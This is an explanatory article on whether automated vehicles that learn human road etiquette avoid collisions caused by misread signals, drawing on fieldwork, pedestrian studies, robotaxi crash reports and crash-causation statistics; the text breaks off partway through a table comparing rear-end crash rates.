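# Road Etiquette for Automated Vehicles, and Whether Learned Norms Prevent Collisions Caused by Misread Signals

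## What road etiquette is and how road users read one another

Road etiquette is the unwritten norms for how drivers, cyclists and pedestrians should yield, wait, merge and signal, beyond what the law requires. The law determines who has the right of way, which is legal priority to pass first through a shared piece of road, but it leaves much else to habit. For example, a driver slows early so that a pedestrian will step out, a cyclist glances back and moves out before passing a parked van, or someone raises a hand in thanks. Software that drives in a city has to interpret such signals, and people have to interpret how the software moves the car.

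An automated vehicle is one whose software does all the driving, at least in a defined area and set of conditions. Systems that steer or brake while a human stays responsible are called driver assistance. A robotaxi is an automated vehicle that carries paying passengers with no driver on board. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operated in 15 US cities in late October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It had about 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, roughly 357,000 a week, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nearly half the miles its cars drove in the state that quarter had no rider aboard, so a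 pedestrian who looked for a face behind the windscreen would often have found the car empty. In China, Baidu's robotaxi service Apollo Go covered about 34 million kilometres in automated mode in the third quarter, and its operations and tests had reached 30 cities by October (Yang, 2026, *百度Q3财报*, a report on Baidu's quarterly results).

### Law, custom and courtesy at a four-way stop

A four-way stop is a junction, common in the United States, where every approach has a stop sign. Cars must legally cross in the order they arrive, and if two arrive at the same time, the one on the right goes first.

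*Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin, 2016) describes fieldwork by a small team of social scientists at Nissan's research centre in Silicon Valley. The team filmed city junctions with fixed cameras, interviewed people on the spot, travelled with drivers and walkers, and collected recordings by cyclists in São Paulo and Amsterdam. At stop junctions they repeatedly saw a practice they named piggybacking. For example, a red car has priority and is crossing, which blocks a blue car that arrived next. A yellow car arrived after the blue one, but its path is clear while the red car blocks the blue one. The yellow driver uses the red car's priority to go at once, instead of waiting for the blue driver to take a turn. This breaks the legal order, but other drivers accept it. Drivers also piggyback on slow-moving bicycles, and pedestrians piggyback on other pedestrians.

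Courtesy is a third influence on who goes first. In one recorded scene at a four-way stop, a woman on foot held her partner back and waved a waiting driver on. The driver waved the couple on in return, and they crossed. The law gave them priority in the crosswalk, although Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin point out that it is unclear whether that priority begins at the kerb or only once a pedestrian has stepped into the road. Neither the woman nor the driver was following a rule about who goes first; each offered to let the other go, and the couple accepted the driver's offer.

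The difference between custom and courtesy matters for safety because other people can anticipate a custom. A blue driver who knows about piggybacking expects the yellow car to come through, but one who doesn't may pull out into its path as soon as the red car clears. Courtesy is harder to predict, which is presumably why drivers often signal it with a wave.

Nissan's engineers quickly embraced piggybacking because their software already tracked the order of arrival and what counts as a clear path. Most of the team's other observations did not fit the system's existing concepts. In one, two women approached a junction as if to cross, stepped into the street, then stopped and pointed while they worked out where to go. The waiting driver saw at once that they were not crossing and drove through. To reach the same conclusion, a computer would have to recognize that the women were together and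 in the middle of a discussion. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin give no counts for any of these practices, and their aim was smooth traffic flow. Their fieldwork shows that the customs exist, but not whether a car that follows them hits fewer people.

### What counts as an interaction

Researchers from traffic engineering, psychology and sociology had long used words such as "conflict" and "interaction" in incompatible ways. Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) tried to make the vocabulary consistent in *Defining interactions*, starting with the space-sharing conflict, an observable situation from which someone can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to be in the same place at the same time in the near future. This is broader than the older engineering notion of a traffic conflict, which requires a collision course, meaning that the road users will hit each other if nobody changes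 speed or direction. For example, two cars approaching a four-way stop may never be on a collision course, but their drivers still have to settle who goes first.

The definition of a space-sharing conflict deliberately depends on the observer. A driver who sees a pedestrian walking towards the road while looking at a phone is clearly facing such a conflict from the driver's own point of view. The pedestrian, who has not seen the car, is not aware of one. A bystander who thinks the pedestrian has noticed the car and means to stop would call it a possible conflict. Markkula and colleagues regard this as a strength, because road users act on what they can see and infer, and none of them has all the facts. The conflict ends for an observer who no longer believes the two parties are heading for the same space at the same time.

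Road users interact only when at least two of them change their behavior because of the conflict. If a pedestrian waits for a car to pass and the driver neither slows nor looks, only the pedestrian has adapted, so by this definition there was no interaction. But if the driver saw the pedestrian early and then deliberately looked away to signal that the car would not yield, an observer could reasonably count that as an interaction.

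Markkula and colleagues then classify what people do in these situations. Every road user has two tasks, moving and perceiving. A behaviour can accomplish either task, give information about it, or ask something of others in relation to it. That makes six kinds of behaviour, and expressing thanks or annoyance is a seventh.

| Kind of behaviour | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Movement-achieving | Determines how the road user moves or stays put | A car brakes |
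| Movement-signalling | Gives information about intended movement | An indicator; braking that shows a car will yield |
| Movement-requesting | Asks others to move in some way | A wave that means "you go" |
| Perception-achieving | Determines what the road user can perceive | A car edges forward for a better view |
| Perception-signalling | Gives information about what the road user perceives | A driver's head turned towards a pedestrian |
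| Perception-requesting | Asks others to notice something | Hazard lights; an attempt to catch someone's eye |
| Appreciation-signalling | Expresses thanks or displeasure | A raised hand; an angry honk |

One act can belong to several rows. A driver who waves a pedestrian across is making a request and, in effect, promising to wait. Markkula and colleagues found no pure requests in the research they reviewed, and they argue that a road user involved in the conflict can hardly make one. A police officer standing at the roadside can make one, because the officer does not intend to drive through the gap.

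The table also separates explicit signals from implicit ones. An explicit signal is an act whose only purpose is to communicate, such as a wave, a horn, an indicator or a lit message. An implicit signal is behaviour that serves the road user's own needs but also tells others something, as when a driver brakes early or edges forward. A pedestrian's glance at an approaching car is implicit, because the pedestrian needs it to see. An automated vehicle has no equivalent of that glance. Its sensors do not usually turn towards what they detect, so an onlooker cannot tell from them whether the car has noticed anybody. Its only implicit signals are in how it moves, unless a designer adds lights or a display.

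Markkula and colleagues do not try to explain which behaviour a person will choose in a given situation, or why. Much of the explanation is etiquette, which narrows the choices to a few that everyone present recognises.

### One crossing, step by step

A woman wants to cross a two-lane street with no traffic light or zebra markings. A car is 70 metres away, approaching at 50 km/h.

A pedestrian at the kerb looks at an approaching car to estimate the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to reach her if it kept its present speed and path. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so one 70 metres away would reach her in about five seconds. In *Agreeing to Cross*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017) studied video of pedestrians filmed from moving cars. They distinguish a look, which typically lasts a second or more, from a glance, which is shorter and is enough when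 the pedestrian is already fairly sure what the driver will do. People look for longer as the time to collision increases, until it reaches about seven seconds for adults and eight for elderly people. Beyond that, their looks become much shorter because the car is too far off to matter.

The driver is also reading her. She is close to the edge with her head turned towards the car, and perhaps one foot is already in the road. Her path alone would be poor evidence of whether she means to cross. In an earlier experiment that Rasouli and colleagues describe, people who saw only pedestrians' trajectories could not judge this correctly; much of the information was in the pedestrians' posture and their leg and head movements. Her gaze may also change what the driver does, since drivers yield more often to pedestrians who look at them.

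Suppose the driver decides to yield and brakes gently. When the car has covered half the distance, it is 35 metres away and has slowed to 25 km/h, so it is still five seconds from her. At its original speed, it would be two and a half seconds away. Early braking is such a readable signal because the time she has left stops shrinking even as the car comes closer. She steps out, and the driver takes this as acceptance and keeps slowing. Halfway across, she checks the car again, as pedestrians in the video often did, and perhaps nods.

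The driver could instead have kept up speed to show that the car would not yield. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2018) reports, from an earlier case study, that drivers sometimes do this. She would then have understood just as clearly that she should stay where she was. Misunderstanding is more likely when the car slows a little for a reason she cannot see, such as an upcoming turn or a driver looking for an address, and she has to guess whether it is slowing for her.

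A signal is misread when someone sees it but expects the sender to do something other than what the sender then does. Failing to see a signal and failing to send one are different problems. Rasouli and Tsotsos report that, in one study, 42% of the traffic conflicts attributed to miscommunication arose while the parties were communicating. In the rest, there was no communication or a necessary part of it was missing. Better etiquette can help with the first kind of conflict, but it does much less for a pedestrian who never looked up.

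### How often movement settles the matter

Rasouli and colleagues drew 346 short clips from about 240 hours of driving and coded 654 samples of pedestrian behaviour. Pedestrians looked in some way before crossing in more than 90% of cases. The researchers counted 162 pedestrian responses to drivers' actions: 71 stops, 29 cases of clearing the path, 24 of slowing down, 14 of speeding up, 13 hand gestures and 11 nods. Thus 85% of the responses were movements rather than gestures. Where there was no traffic signal, most pedestrians who crossed did so after the driver had slowed or stopped.

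*Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan, Giles and colleagues, 2021) reports roadside observations of 701 interactions between pedestrians and vehicles. Observers annotated the interactions using a protocol with 20 categories of event. Honking, flashed headlights and hand gestures were rare at every site. Pedestrians questioned afterwards were more likely to say they had relied on the vehicle's behaviour than on cues from the driver.

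These two studies used different methods but reached much the same conclusion, and *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) cites several more that support it. I would not rely on the exact percentages.

Of the 346 clips, 276 came from one Ukrainian city, Kremenchuk. Counting also cannot show why a pedestrian crosses after a car brakes for her, because braking gives her both information and more time. She may have understood the braking as an offer, or she may have seen that the gap was now big enough.

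Eye contact is harder to count than gestures because a camera can record that a pedestrian's head is turned towards a car, but not whether two people's eyes met. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) distinguishes looking to see from looking to communicate an intent. It cites US Department of Transportation advice that pedestrians seek eye contact to confirm that drivers have seen them. Some researchers hold that pedestrians seek eye contact only when a car behaves unexpectedly. The 2019 paper suggests that such confirmation is infeasible in most encounters with an approaching car, and that seeking eye contact is itself the signal. If that is right, a pedestrian can send the signal to a car with nobody in it, provided the software registers a turned head.

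Explicit signals still matter. According to research reviewed in *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space*, pedestrians nod and gesture to clear up misunderstandings. Such gestures are rare, but they probably occur mostly when road users can't tell from each other's movements who will go first. A driving system that ignored them would handle most crossings without trouble but might do badly in these unclear cases.

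### The same signal in another place

A British driver who flashes the headlights at someone waiting to pull out is commonly said to mean "go ahead", although the Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules, allows flashing only to let other road users know you are there. In Italy, a flash from an oncoming car is said to mean the opposite, that the driver is coming through. A visitor to Rome who interprets the flash the British way may step out in front of a car whose driver doesn't intend to stop. The examples that Markkula and colleagues collected from earlier research include both meanings and a third, in which a driver flashes at a slower car ahead to get it to speed up or move over.

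The meaning of a signal can also change from street to street. On an open road, a driver who speeds up towards a crossing is clearly refusing to yield. Yet a few of the pedestrians whom Rasouli and colleagues studied crossed in front of accelerating cars, either because the car was very far off, on average more than 25 seconds away, or because it was in congested traffic and they could expect it to stop again shortly. Hand gestures also depend on context. Rasouli and Tsotsos show pedestrians whose gestures, seen without their surroundings, could mean yielding, a request for priority, thanks, or a greeting to a friend across the street.

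A driving system therefore has to interpret signals using the local convention and the situation together, not just a fixed list of meanings. A company that moves its cars from Phoenix to London or Tokyo has to recheck the conventions they rely on. Developers can write these conventions down as rules or extract them from recordings of human traffic. A learned norm is a regularity that a driving system acquires from such data instead of from a hand-written rule.

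### From familiar norms to fewer collisions

The case for teaching etiquette to automated vehicles as a safety measure rests on a chain of four links:

1. The vehicle follows the norms that people around it already know.
2. People therefore predict its movements better.
3. Because they predict better, they misread fewer of its signals, and the vehicle, knowing the same norms, misreads fewer of theirs.
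4. Fewer collisions follow.

Some evidence supports the chain. Studies that Markkula and colleagues review suggest that pedestrians interpret automated vehicles much as they do ordinary cars, which the second link requires. Markkula and colleagues also cite crash research in which one driver's belief that another would yield was a key factor in fatal junction crashes.

Each link can fail even when the others hold. A car may match the average behaviour of human drivers and still brake at an odd moment in an encounter where timing matters. People who can predict that a car will always stop for them may start stepping out in front of it. A road user may understand a signal correctly and still be hit because the other party was going too fast or didn't look.

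There is also a limit to how many collisions norm-following can prevent by avoiding misread signals. Let *m* be the share of an automated vehicle's collisions that would not have happened without a misread signal, and *r* the fraction of those that norm-following prevents. Collisions then fall by at most *m* × *r*, less any new ones the norms cause. If, hypothetically, *m* were 10% and *r* were 50%, collisions would fall by at most 5%. The same etiquette could still improve nearly every encounter on the road by sparing people hesitations and false starts. Piggybacking, for example, saves drivers time at a four-way stop and may make an automated vehicle pleasanter to share a junction with, but the time saved is not evidence about *m* or *r*.

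## How a misread signal becomes a collision

A misread signal leads to a collision in four steps. Someone sends a signal. Another road user misjudges from it what will happen next, acts on that judgment, and then has too little time to correct the mistake. Most misreadings do not cause a collision, because somebody notices the error and brakes, swerves or jumps back.

The woman at the kerb in the previous section shows how much the outcome of a misread signal depends on the time left to react. Suppose she steps out because she wrongly thinks that a car doing 25 km/h has slowed for her. If the car is 35 metres away, the driver has five seconds to see her and stop. If she makes the same mistake when the car is only 10 metres away, it will reach her in less than a second and a half, perhaps before the driver has touched the brake.

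Let *T* be the time to collision when the first evidence of the mistake appears, *d* the delay before braking starts, *v* the car's speed and *a* its deceleration. A braking car needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, which it would have covered in *v*/2*a* seconds at its original speed. It therefore stops in time only if

*T* > *d* + *v*/2*a*.

With hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, *v*/2*a* is about 0.5 seconds at 25 km/h, 1 second at 50 km/h and 1.3 seconds at 40 mph (64 km/h). In a city, *d* is often the larger term, and it varies widely.

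Encounters with automated vehicles can go wrong in three ways: a person misreads the vehicle, the vehicle's software misreads a person, or both wait and then go at the same time. In all three, *d* depends on how firmly someone expected something else to happen.

### Why people react late

Traffic engineers have traditionally used standard response times, such as 0.7 seconds for an event the driver expects and 1.5 seconds for a complete surprise. These figures assume that the event has a clear beginning, but real conflicts often lack one. For example, it is hard to say when a car creeping out of a driveway becomes a hazard.

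Engström, Liu and colleagues, in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, proposed measuring response time from the point of surprise. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that timing starts when evidence first contradicts what the road user expected, and that the road user responds once enough surprising evidence has built up. A driver who is sure that a van will wait needs more evidence before braking than one who has doubts.

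Schumann, Engström and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Waymo turned this into a computer model in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025). The simulated driver repeatedly predicts several paths that another car might take, and gives more weight to those that obey norms such as staying in lane or yielding. Without that bias it would take evasive action far too often, since any car in the next lane could in principle swerve. At each step the model also scores how badly its current plan fits the predicted future, and it searches for a completely new plan only when the running total of these scores reaches a threshold. Once the other car breaks a norm, the model relaxes its assumption that the car will obey norms.

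In one simulated run, the car in front brakes hard. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough evidence for a new plan, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot between the pedals. The total delay is 1.4 seconds.

Ambiguous evidence can make drivers take much longer to react. *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving-simulator study in which an oncoming car unexpectedly steered towards the participant's lane. Participants typically took about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds from the start of that movement to brake or steer. Most avoided the car when it came across at a steep or shallow angle, but most collided with it at a medium angle, when it headed straight for them. The paper's driver model collided in 82.3% of its medium-angle runs. In one of these, it first steered slightly towards the shoulder, apparently because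 it still gave too much weight to the chance that the other car would return to its own lane.

Schumann and colleagues had tuned the model by hand to match these results, so the agreement alone is weak evidence. A better test was a junction scenario they had not tuned it for, in which another car turned right on red into the driver's path. The model again came close to human behaviour. In that experiment, people's response times and collision rates changed significantly when they met the scenario again, as one would predict if expectation matters. Late or failed responses also have other causes. When the researchers let the model consider ten times as many plans, medium-angle collisions fell from 82.3% to 51.6%.

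If this account is right, shared norms let people drive without treating every other car as a threat, but they also delay the response when somebody breaks them. An automated vehicle that behaves like a human driver nearly all the time, and then stops for no visible reason, could surprise people more than one that always drives oddly. This is an inference from the model and would need testing on real roads.

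### A person misreads the vehicle: Las Vegas, 2017

On 8 November 2017, an automated shuttle in downtown Las Vegas was on its first day of carrying passengers. It had no steering wheel or pedals, and was carrying seven passengers and an attendant. It turned into a street where a delivery truck was reversing into an alley. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what happened next in *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*.

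The shuttle detected the truck at 45 metres and began to slow at 30. Its makers had programmed it to stop 3 metres from any obstacle in its path, and it did so. The truck kept coming. The attendant and passengers waved, and the attendant hit the window to get the driver's attention. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's right front tyre hit it. Nobody was hurt.

The truck driver had made deliveries in the area for at least 15 years. He had put his flashers on, waved two cars past, and seen the shuttle turn into the street. He knew it was automated, and told investigators he had assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away. After seeing the shuttle, he looked left, waited for a pedestrian to clear the alley, and looked back to the right at about the moment of impact.

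The driver took the shuttle's approach down the street as a signal that it would stay well back, so he kept reversing while he watched the other side. Eleven seconds would normally be ample time to correct this mistake, but the driver was not looking and the attendant had no quick way to alert him. The horn was on a hand-held controller stored in an enclosed space at one end of the cabin.

The NTSB identified the probable cause as the driver reversing into the alley and expecting the shuttle to leave him enough room to finish. It named the attendant's inability to take manual control as a contributing factor. Police cited the driver because the alley was exit-only. The shuttle's operator, Keolis, later told attendants to keep the controller at hand throughout each trip.

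Familiar etiquette would plausibly have prevented this collision. When a large truck is reversing with its flashers on, drivers usually wait well back, because its front end swings out as it turns. If the truck keeps coming, they honk or back up. The shuttle kept the same 3 metres from a reversing truck as from anything else in its way. Still, a horn within the attendant's reach might have been enough to prevent the collision, without the shuttle having to learn any norms.

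### The vehicle misreads a driver: Google, Cruise and Zoox

On 14 February 2016, a Google test car was preparing to turn right off a major boulevard in Mountain View, California, when it detected sandbags around a storm drain, according to DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* (2016). The car had moved to the right-hand side of the wide lane, and to get round the sandbags it had to edge back towards the middle, where a bus was approaching from behind. In its accident report to the state, Google said the test driver saw the bus in the mirror and believed it would slow or stop. About three seconds later the car, moving at less than 2 mph, hit the side of the bus, which was going about 15 mph. Nobody was injured, and Google accepted at least some responsibility.

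The test driver, who knew the local customs well, was watching the bus and made the same wrong prediction as the software, so it is doubtful that ordinary road etiquette would have helped. A more specific expectation might have helped. Google said afterwards that it had changed its software to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often than cars do. The car could also have avoided the collision more simply, by checking whether the bus was slowing before moving into the gap, since at under 2 mph it could have stopped within about 6 centimetres.

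Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, won permission to charge fares in San Francisco on 2 June 2022 (Carrier Management, 2022). The next night, one of its driverless cars was travelling east on Geary Boulevard and started to turn left on a green light, across oncoming traffic, into Spruce Street. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Car Crash Under Review* gives the location and reports that people in both vehicles were treated for minor injuries after the crash.

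Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) describes an oncoming Toyota Prius travelling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that the Prius would turn right, across the Cruise car's path and into the same side street. To avoid a head-on crash, a safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard, and the Cruise car stopped mid-turn. The Prius then left the turning lane, went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

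The software's reliance on a norm contributed to the mistake. Cars in a right-turn lane usually turn right, and the software predicted from the Prius's position that it would. But the Prius was going too fast to make the turn. Rounding a street corner with a 10-metre radius at 40 mph would take more than three times the sideways grip of ordinary tyres, so it would first have had to brake hard. A cautious human driver might have noticed this and waited for the Prius to pass before turning, but many would not have, and the police report put most of the blame on the Prius driver. Familiar etiquette alone would therefore probably not have prevented the crash, though a prediction that gave more weight to the Prius's speed might have.

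Cruise defended the braking as the less dangerous of two risks, and counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. It also told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, that its updated software would have taken a different path and avoided the collision. Both statements can be true, but the second means that a better option existed. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the company issued the recall because NHTSA suggested it as the proper way to inform the public. By then Cruise had already updated all 80 affected systems.

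A more familiar signal led to a crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, when an empty robotaxi from Amazon's company Zoox collided with a passenger car. Nobody was injured. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), the fault arose when a robotaxi was travelling at more than 40 mph and another car edged towards its lane from a driveway, then stopped. The software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would keep coming, and plan the robotaxi's path on that basis. By the time the error was clear, it was too late to avoid a collision.

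NHTSA describes the other car approaching slowly and then stopping, but *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025) quotes a public statement from Zoox that the car approached quickly and then yielded. The difference affects how bad the misreading was, because a fast approach is much stronger evidence than a slow one that a driver means to pull out.

If the car was creeping, etiquette would plausibly have prevented the collision. Drivers leaving a driveway with a poor view often edge forward to check for traffic, then wait. Other drivers know this, so they keep to their lane and get ready to brake. In the classification by Markkula and colleagues, the driver was moving to see, but the software interpreted the movement as the start of a turn into the road. A system could learn the difference from recordings of driveways. A system without the norm could also avoid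 the collision if it kept both possibilities open and slowed down until it was clear which was right.

Zoox paused all its driverless operations after the crash. Two days later, simulations confirmed that the problem arose only above 40 mph, and the company resumed service in areas with lower maximum speeds. It had updated the software on every affected vehicle by 17 April, and it filed the recall, covering 270 vehicles, on 1 May.

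Cruise and Zoox wrote their own accounts of these crashes, and neither recall report includes the underlying sensor data. A broader analysis suggests that mistaken expectations also contribute to crashes beyond a few well-known cases. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, studied crash reports that manufacturers filed in California. They identified habitual violations and "expectations of certain behavior" as two significant causal factors in crashes at junctions.

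### Both wait, then both go

When it is unclear who should go first on the road, each party can see the other waiting, take it as an offer, and start to move. Something similar happens when two people meet in a narrow corridor. They sometimes stop, step the same way and stop again.

If two drivers each start at a random moment within the same four seconds, and each needs one second to notice that the other has moved, both will start in 1 − (3/4)², or about 44%, of encounters. A shared convention about whose turn it is removes most of this risk. A driver who waits much longer than is customary brings the risk back, because the others assume that the turn is now theirs.

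Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen documented such encounters in *The Halting Problem*, a paper presented at a human-computer interaction conference in 2023. Vinkhuyzen had earlier co-written the account of Nissan's fieldwork on piggybacking. According to the University of Copenhagen (2023), they analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, studying individual sequences in depth. Enthusiasts filmed the videos while riding in Waymo and Tesla cars. Tesla's system is driver assistance, so the sample mixes two kinds of vehicle.

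Choi describes the best-known sequence in *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions*. A family of four is standing at the kerb of a residential street with no marked crossing. A driverless car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway for 11 seconds. The car moves off just as the family starts to cross, so they jump back onto the pavement. Someone in the back seat opens the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

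Both sides misread each other. The adults waved the car on, but it didn't move. They then took its long stop as an offer to let them cross, as most pedestrians would, and stepped out. The footage doesn't show why the car started when it did. The software may have predicted from their standing still that they would not cross. They had time to jump back because the car was starting from rest.

A human driver would probably have gone when the adults waved, or stopped and let them cross. Either would have avoided the near miss. A system can do the second without understanding waving. Once it has stopped for people at the kerb, it only has to watch whether they start to walk, and stay stopped if they do.

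In another sequence, a car with the right of way at a junction let five others go first. Brown explained that it had failed to recognise that the other drivers were slowing to yield. This wasted time and probably confused the other drivers, but it is not evidence of danger. The collection also cannot show how often any of this happens, since people may post their more eventful rides. It dates from 2023 or earlier, and the software has changed since.

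The researchers later argued in The Conversation that the cars most often responded to anything unusual by stopping, even if it was only a slightly misplaced traffic cone or another driver's slow start at a four-way stop. A stopped car blocks the way, and other people interpret the stop as a signal, though engineers may regard stopping as neutral and safe while the software works out what to do.

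Brown's group was still finding the problem in 2026. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars*, Brown describes filming automated cars at four-way junctions in the United States. The cars stop and take a very long time to decide whether to go. When one finally starts, another car sometimes starts at the same moment, and the automated car stops again. Hannah Pelikan, who has spent long periods filming aboard automated shuttle buses, points out that human interaction has no "time-out mode". If people make room for a bus, it should go quickly, because they will take hesitation to mean that it isn't coming.

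Neither researcher gives a count, and the encounters they describe end in confusion and annoyance rather than crashes. At a four-way stop the cars start from rest, so *v*/2*a* is very small and a second stop usually solves the problem. The same hesitation would be more dangerous in front of a cyclist who has already committed to a gap or a driver following close behind.

### When courtesy causes the crash

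People can also follow etiquette, understand each other and still cause a collision. Suppose a driver wants to turn left across two oncoming lanes. Traffic in the nearer lane has stopped, and a driver there leaves a gap and waves the turning driver through. The farther lane is still moving, and a third vehicle is approaching in it at 30 mph. Its driver and the turning driver can't see each other until the turning car comes out from behind the stopped traffic.

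If the third vehicle is 15 metres away when the turning car appears, it will reach the car in 1.1 seconds. Braking hard to a stop would take nearly all of that distance, even if the driver reacted instantly. The driver will probably react slowly, because they have the right of way and expect turning traffic to wait.

The driver who waved promised to wait and did so. The turning driver mistakenly treated the wave as information about the other lane, which the waving driver may never have checked. A police officer directing traffic can stop the other lanes and then assure a driver that they are clear, but a driver in a queue can't. Under the Highway Code, British drivers should not wave pedestrians across at a zebra crossing, because another vehicle may be approaching.

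By the definition in the previous section, this crash does not involve a misread signal, because the sender did what the receiver expected. It would therefore count among the new collisions that norm-following can cause, not towards *m*, the share of collisions that better-understood signals could prevent. An automated vehicle that learned from human drivers to stop and leave gaps could cause a crash like this without waving, because people also take a stop as an invitation. Before opening a gap, the vehicle would need to check the lanes that the person accepting the offer cannot see.

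## How many collisions come from misread signals

No standard crash statistic covers collisions caused by misread signals, so any estimate has to start from categories that overlap with them. The most detailed of these categories come from investigators who questioned human drivers at the roadside.

### What investigators recorded about human drivers

NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) covers 5,471 crashes between July 2005 and December 2007, weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. Researchers had permission to reach the scene before police cleared it. They talked to drivers and witnesses while memories were fresh and checked their accounts against skid marks and damage. For each crash, they chose one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash unavoidable.

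In 5,096 crashes they attributed the critical reason to a driver. The shares below are weighted percentages of those crashes.

| Critical reason | Share | Overlap with misread signals |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate surveillance (did not look, or looked and did not see) | 20.3% | Little: an unseen signal is not a misread one |
| Too fast for the conditions or for a curve | 13.3% | Little |
| Distraction inside the vehicle | 10.7% | Little |
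| False assumption of other's action | 4.5% | The closest match |
| Misjudgment of gap or other's speed | 3.2% | Partial |
| Other or unknown decision error | 6.2% | Unknown |
| Other or unknown driver error | 7.9% | Unknown |

False assumptions and misjudged gaps together account for 7.7%. About 31% of all the crashes in the survey involved only one vehicle, so there was usually no other driver to misread. If every false assumption and misjudged gap occurred in a crash between two or more vehicles, they account for about 10% of those crashes.

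The table gives only one critical reason per crash, often the last thing to go wrong. NHTSA warns that the choice can be subjective and implies neither cause nor fault. Suppose a driver turns left in front of an oncoming car whose indicator is flashing for a turn it never makes. The investigator may record a false assumption by the turning driver, though the forgotten indicator, the oncoming car's speed, or a phone call that slowed the turning driver's reaction may have been just as necessary to the crash.

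The categories also fit the definition of a misread signal poorly. A driver on a main road who never looks at a car in a side street may falsely assume that it will wait at its stop sign, but that driver has not misread a signal. A driver who misjudges a gap may have correctly understood that the other driver intended to keep going, and been wrong only about the speed.

The 7.7% leaves out other misreadings. A distracted driver who glances up and wrongly assumes a slowing car is yielding may be counted under distraction. Investigators could attribute a critical reason only to a driver, a vehicle or the environment, so the table has no category for a pedestrian who misread an approaching car. The survey also included only crashes after which at least one light vehicle needed towing, which excludes most low-speed bumps, such as when two drivers both start at a four-way stop.

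British police officers who attend a crash can instead record up to six contributory factors from a standard list, which includes "failed to judge other person's path or speed" and "failed to signal or misleading signal". Department for Transport tables from the 2010s show that officers recorded the misjudgment in roughly a fifth of crashes and the missing or misleading signal in only a few per cent.

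The British share for misjudgment is higher than the American one partly because British officers can record misjudgment alongside another explanation for a crash. The British category also combines two errors, misjudging another road user's path and misjudging their speed. The factor for misleading signals covers the sender's mistake, usually with an indicator, so its low figure does not show that misreading is rare. Most signals between road users are movements, and officers would be more likely to record a misreading of a car's braking as misjudged path or speed.

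### The claim about rear-end crashes

Misread signals could cause a different share of collisions for automated vehicles than for human-driven ones, because people have less practice at predicting what automated vehicles will do. People often claim that other drivers hit them from behind for this reason. For example, a robotaxi starts to pull out at a give-way line. The driver behind assumes it is going, looks over a shoulder for the next gap in traffic, and drives into the robotaxi when it stops again. In a front-to-rear crash like this, the vehicle behind is called the striking vehicle and the one in front the struck vehicle.

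The claim goes back to the first crash reports that California required from companies testing automated vehicles. Favarò and colleagues (2017) analysed the reports from September 2014 to March 2017. According to Jang's summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), they found that in most of the crashes another vehicle hit the automated one from behind, usually when it was stopped or nearly stopped. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) covers 168 California crashes from 2015 to 2019 and lists the automated vehicle as yielding in 59 of them. A driver who expects the automated vehicle ahead to go may plausibly misread it when it yields, but the law often requires it to yield.

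These reports describe test cars from about a decade ago, most with a human at the wheel ready to take over. California also required a report for any amount of damage, so the files include many scrapes that ordinary drivers would not have reported.

The share of crashes that are rear-end can also mislead, because it can be higher even where such crashes are less frequent. Over 271.3 million miles with no human driver, up to June 2026, Waymo's vehicles were in about 180 crashes in which someone reported an injury. Of these, 88, or nearly half, were rear-end crashes. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have about 1,020 injury crashes, of which 169, or a sixth, would be rear-end. The share is therefore almost three times as high for Waymo, although its number of rear-end crashes per mile is 48% lower. Its share is higher because its crashes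 with other vehicles at junctions fell much further, from an expected 404 to 15.

### Three comparisons with human drivers

A fair test must compare automated vehicles with human drivers and distinguish the striking vehicle from the struck one. Three recent studies do this, each using a different measure.

| Study | Crashes counted | Compared with | Rear-end result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | Waymo crashes with any reported injury, 56.7 million miles to January 2025 | Human crashes per mile, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most | 17 fewer striking and 8 more struck than expected |
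| Teoh and colleagues | Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would report to police, about 50 million miles, 2021–2024 | Human police-reported crashes per mile in the same urban areas | Striking 91% lower, struck 40% lower |
| Jang | Crashes of all US operators that involved a clear injury, a tow or an airbag, 2021–2024 | Striking crashes against struck crashes, without mileage | 0.121 striking for each struck, against 1.000 for humans |

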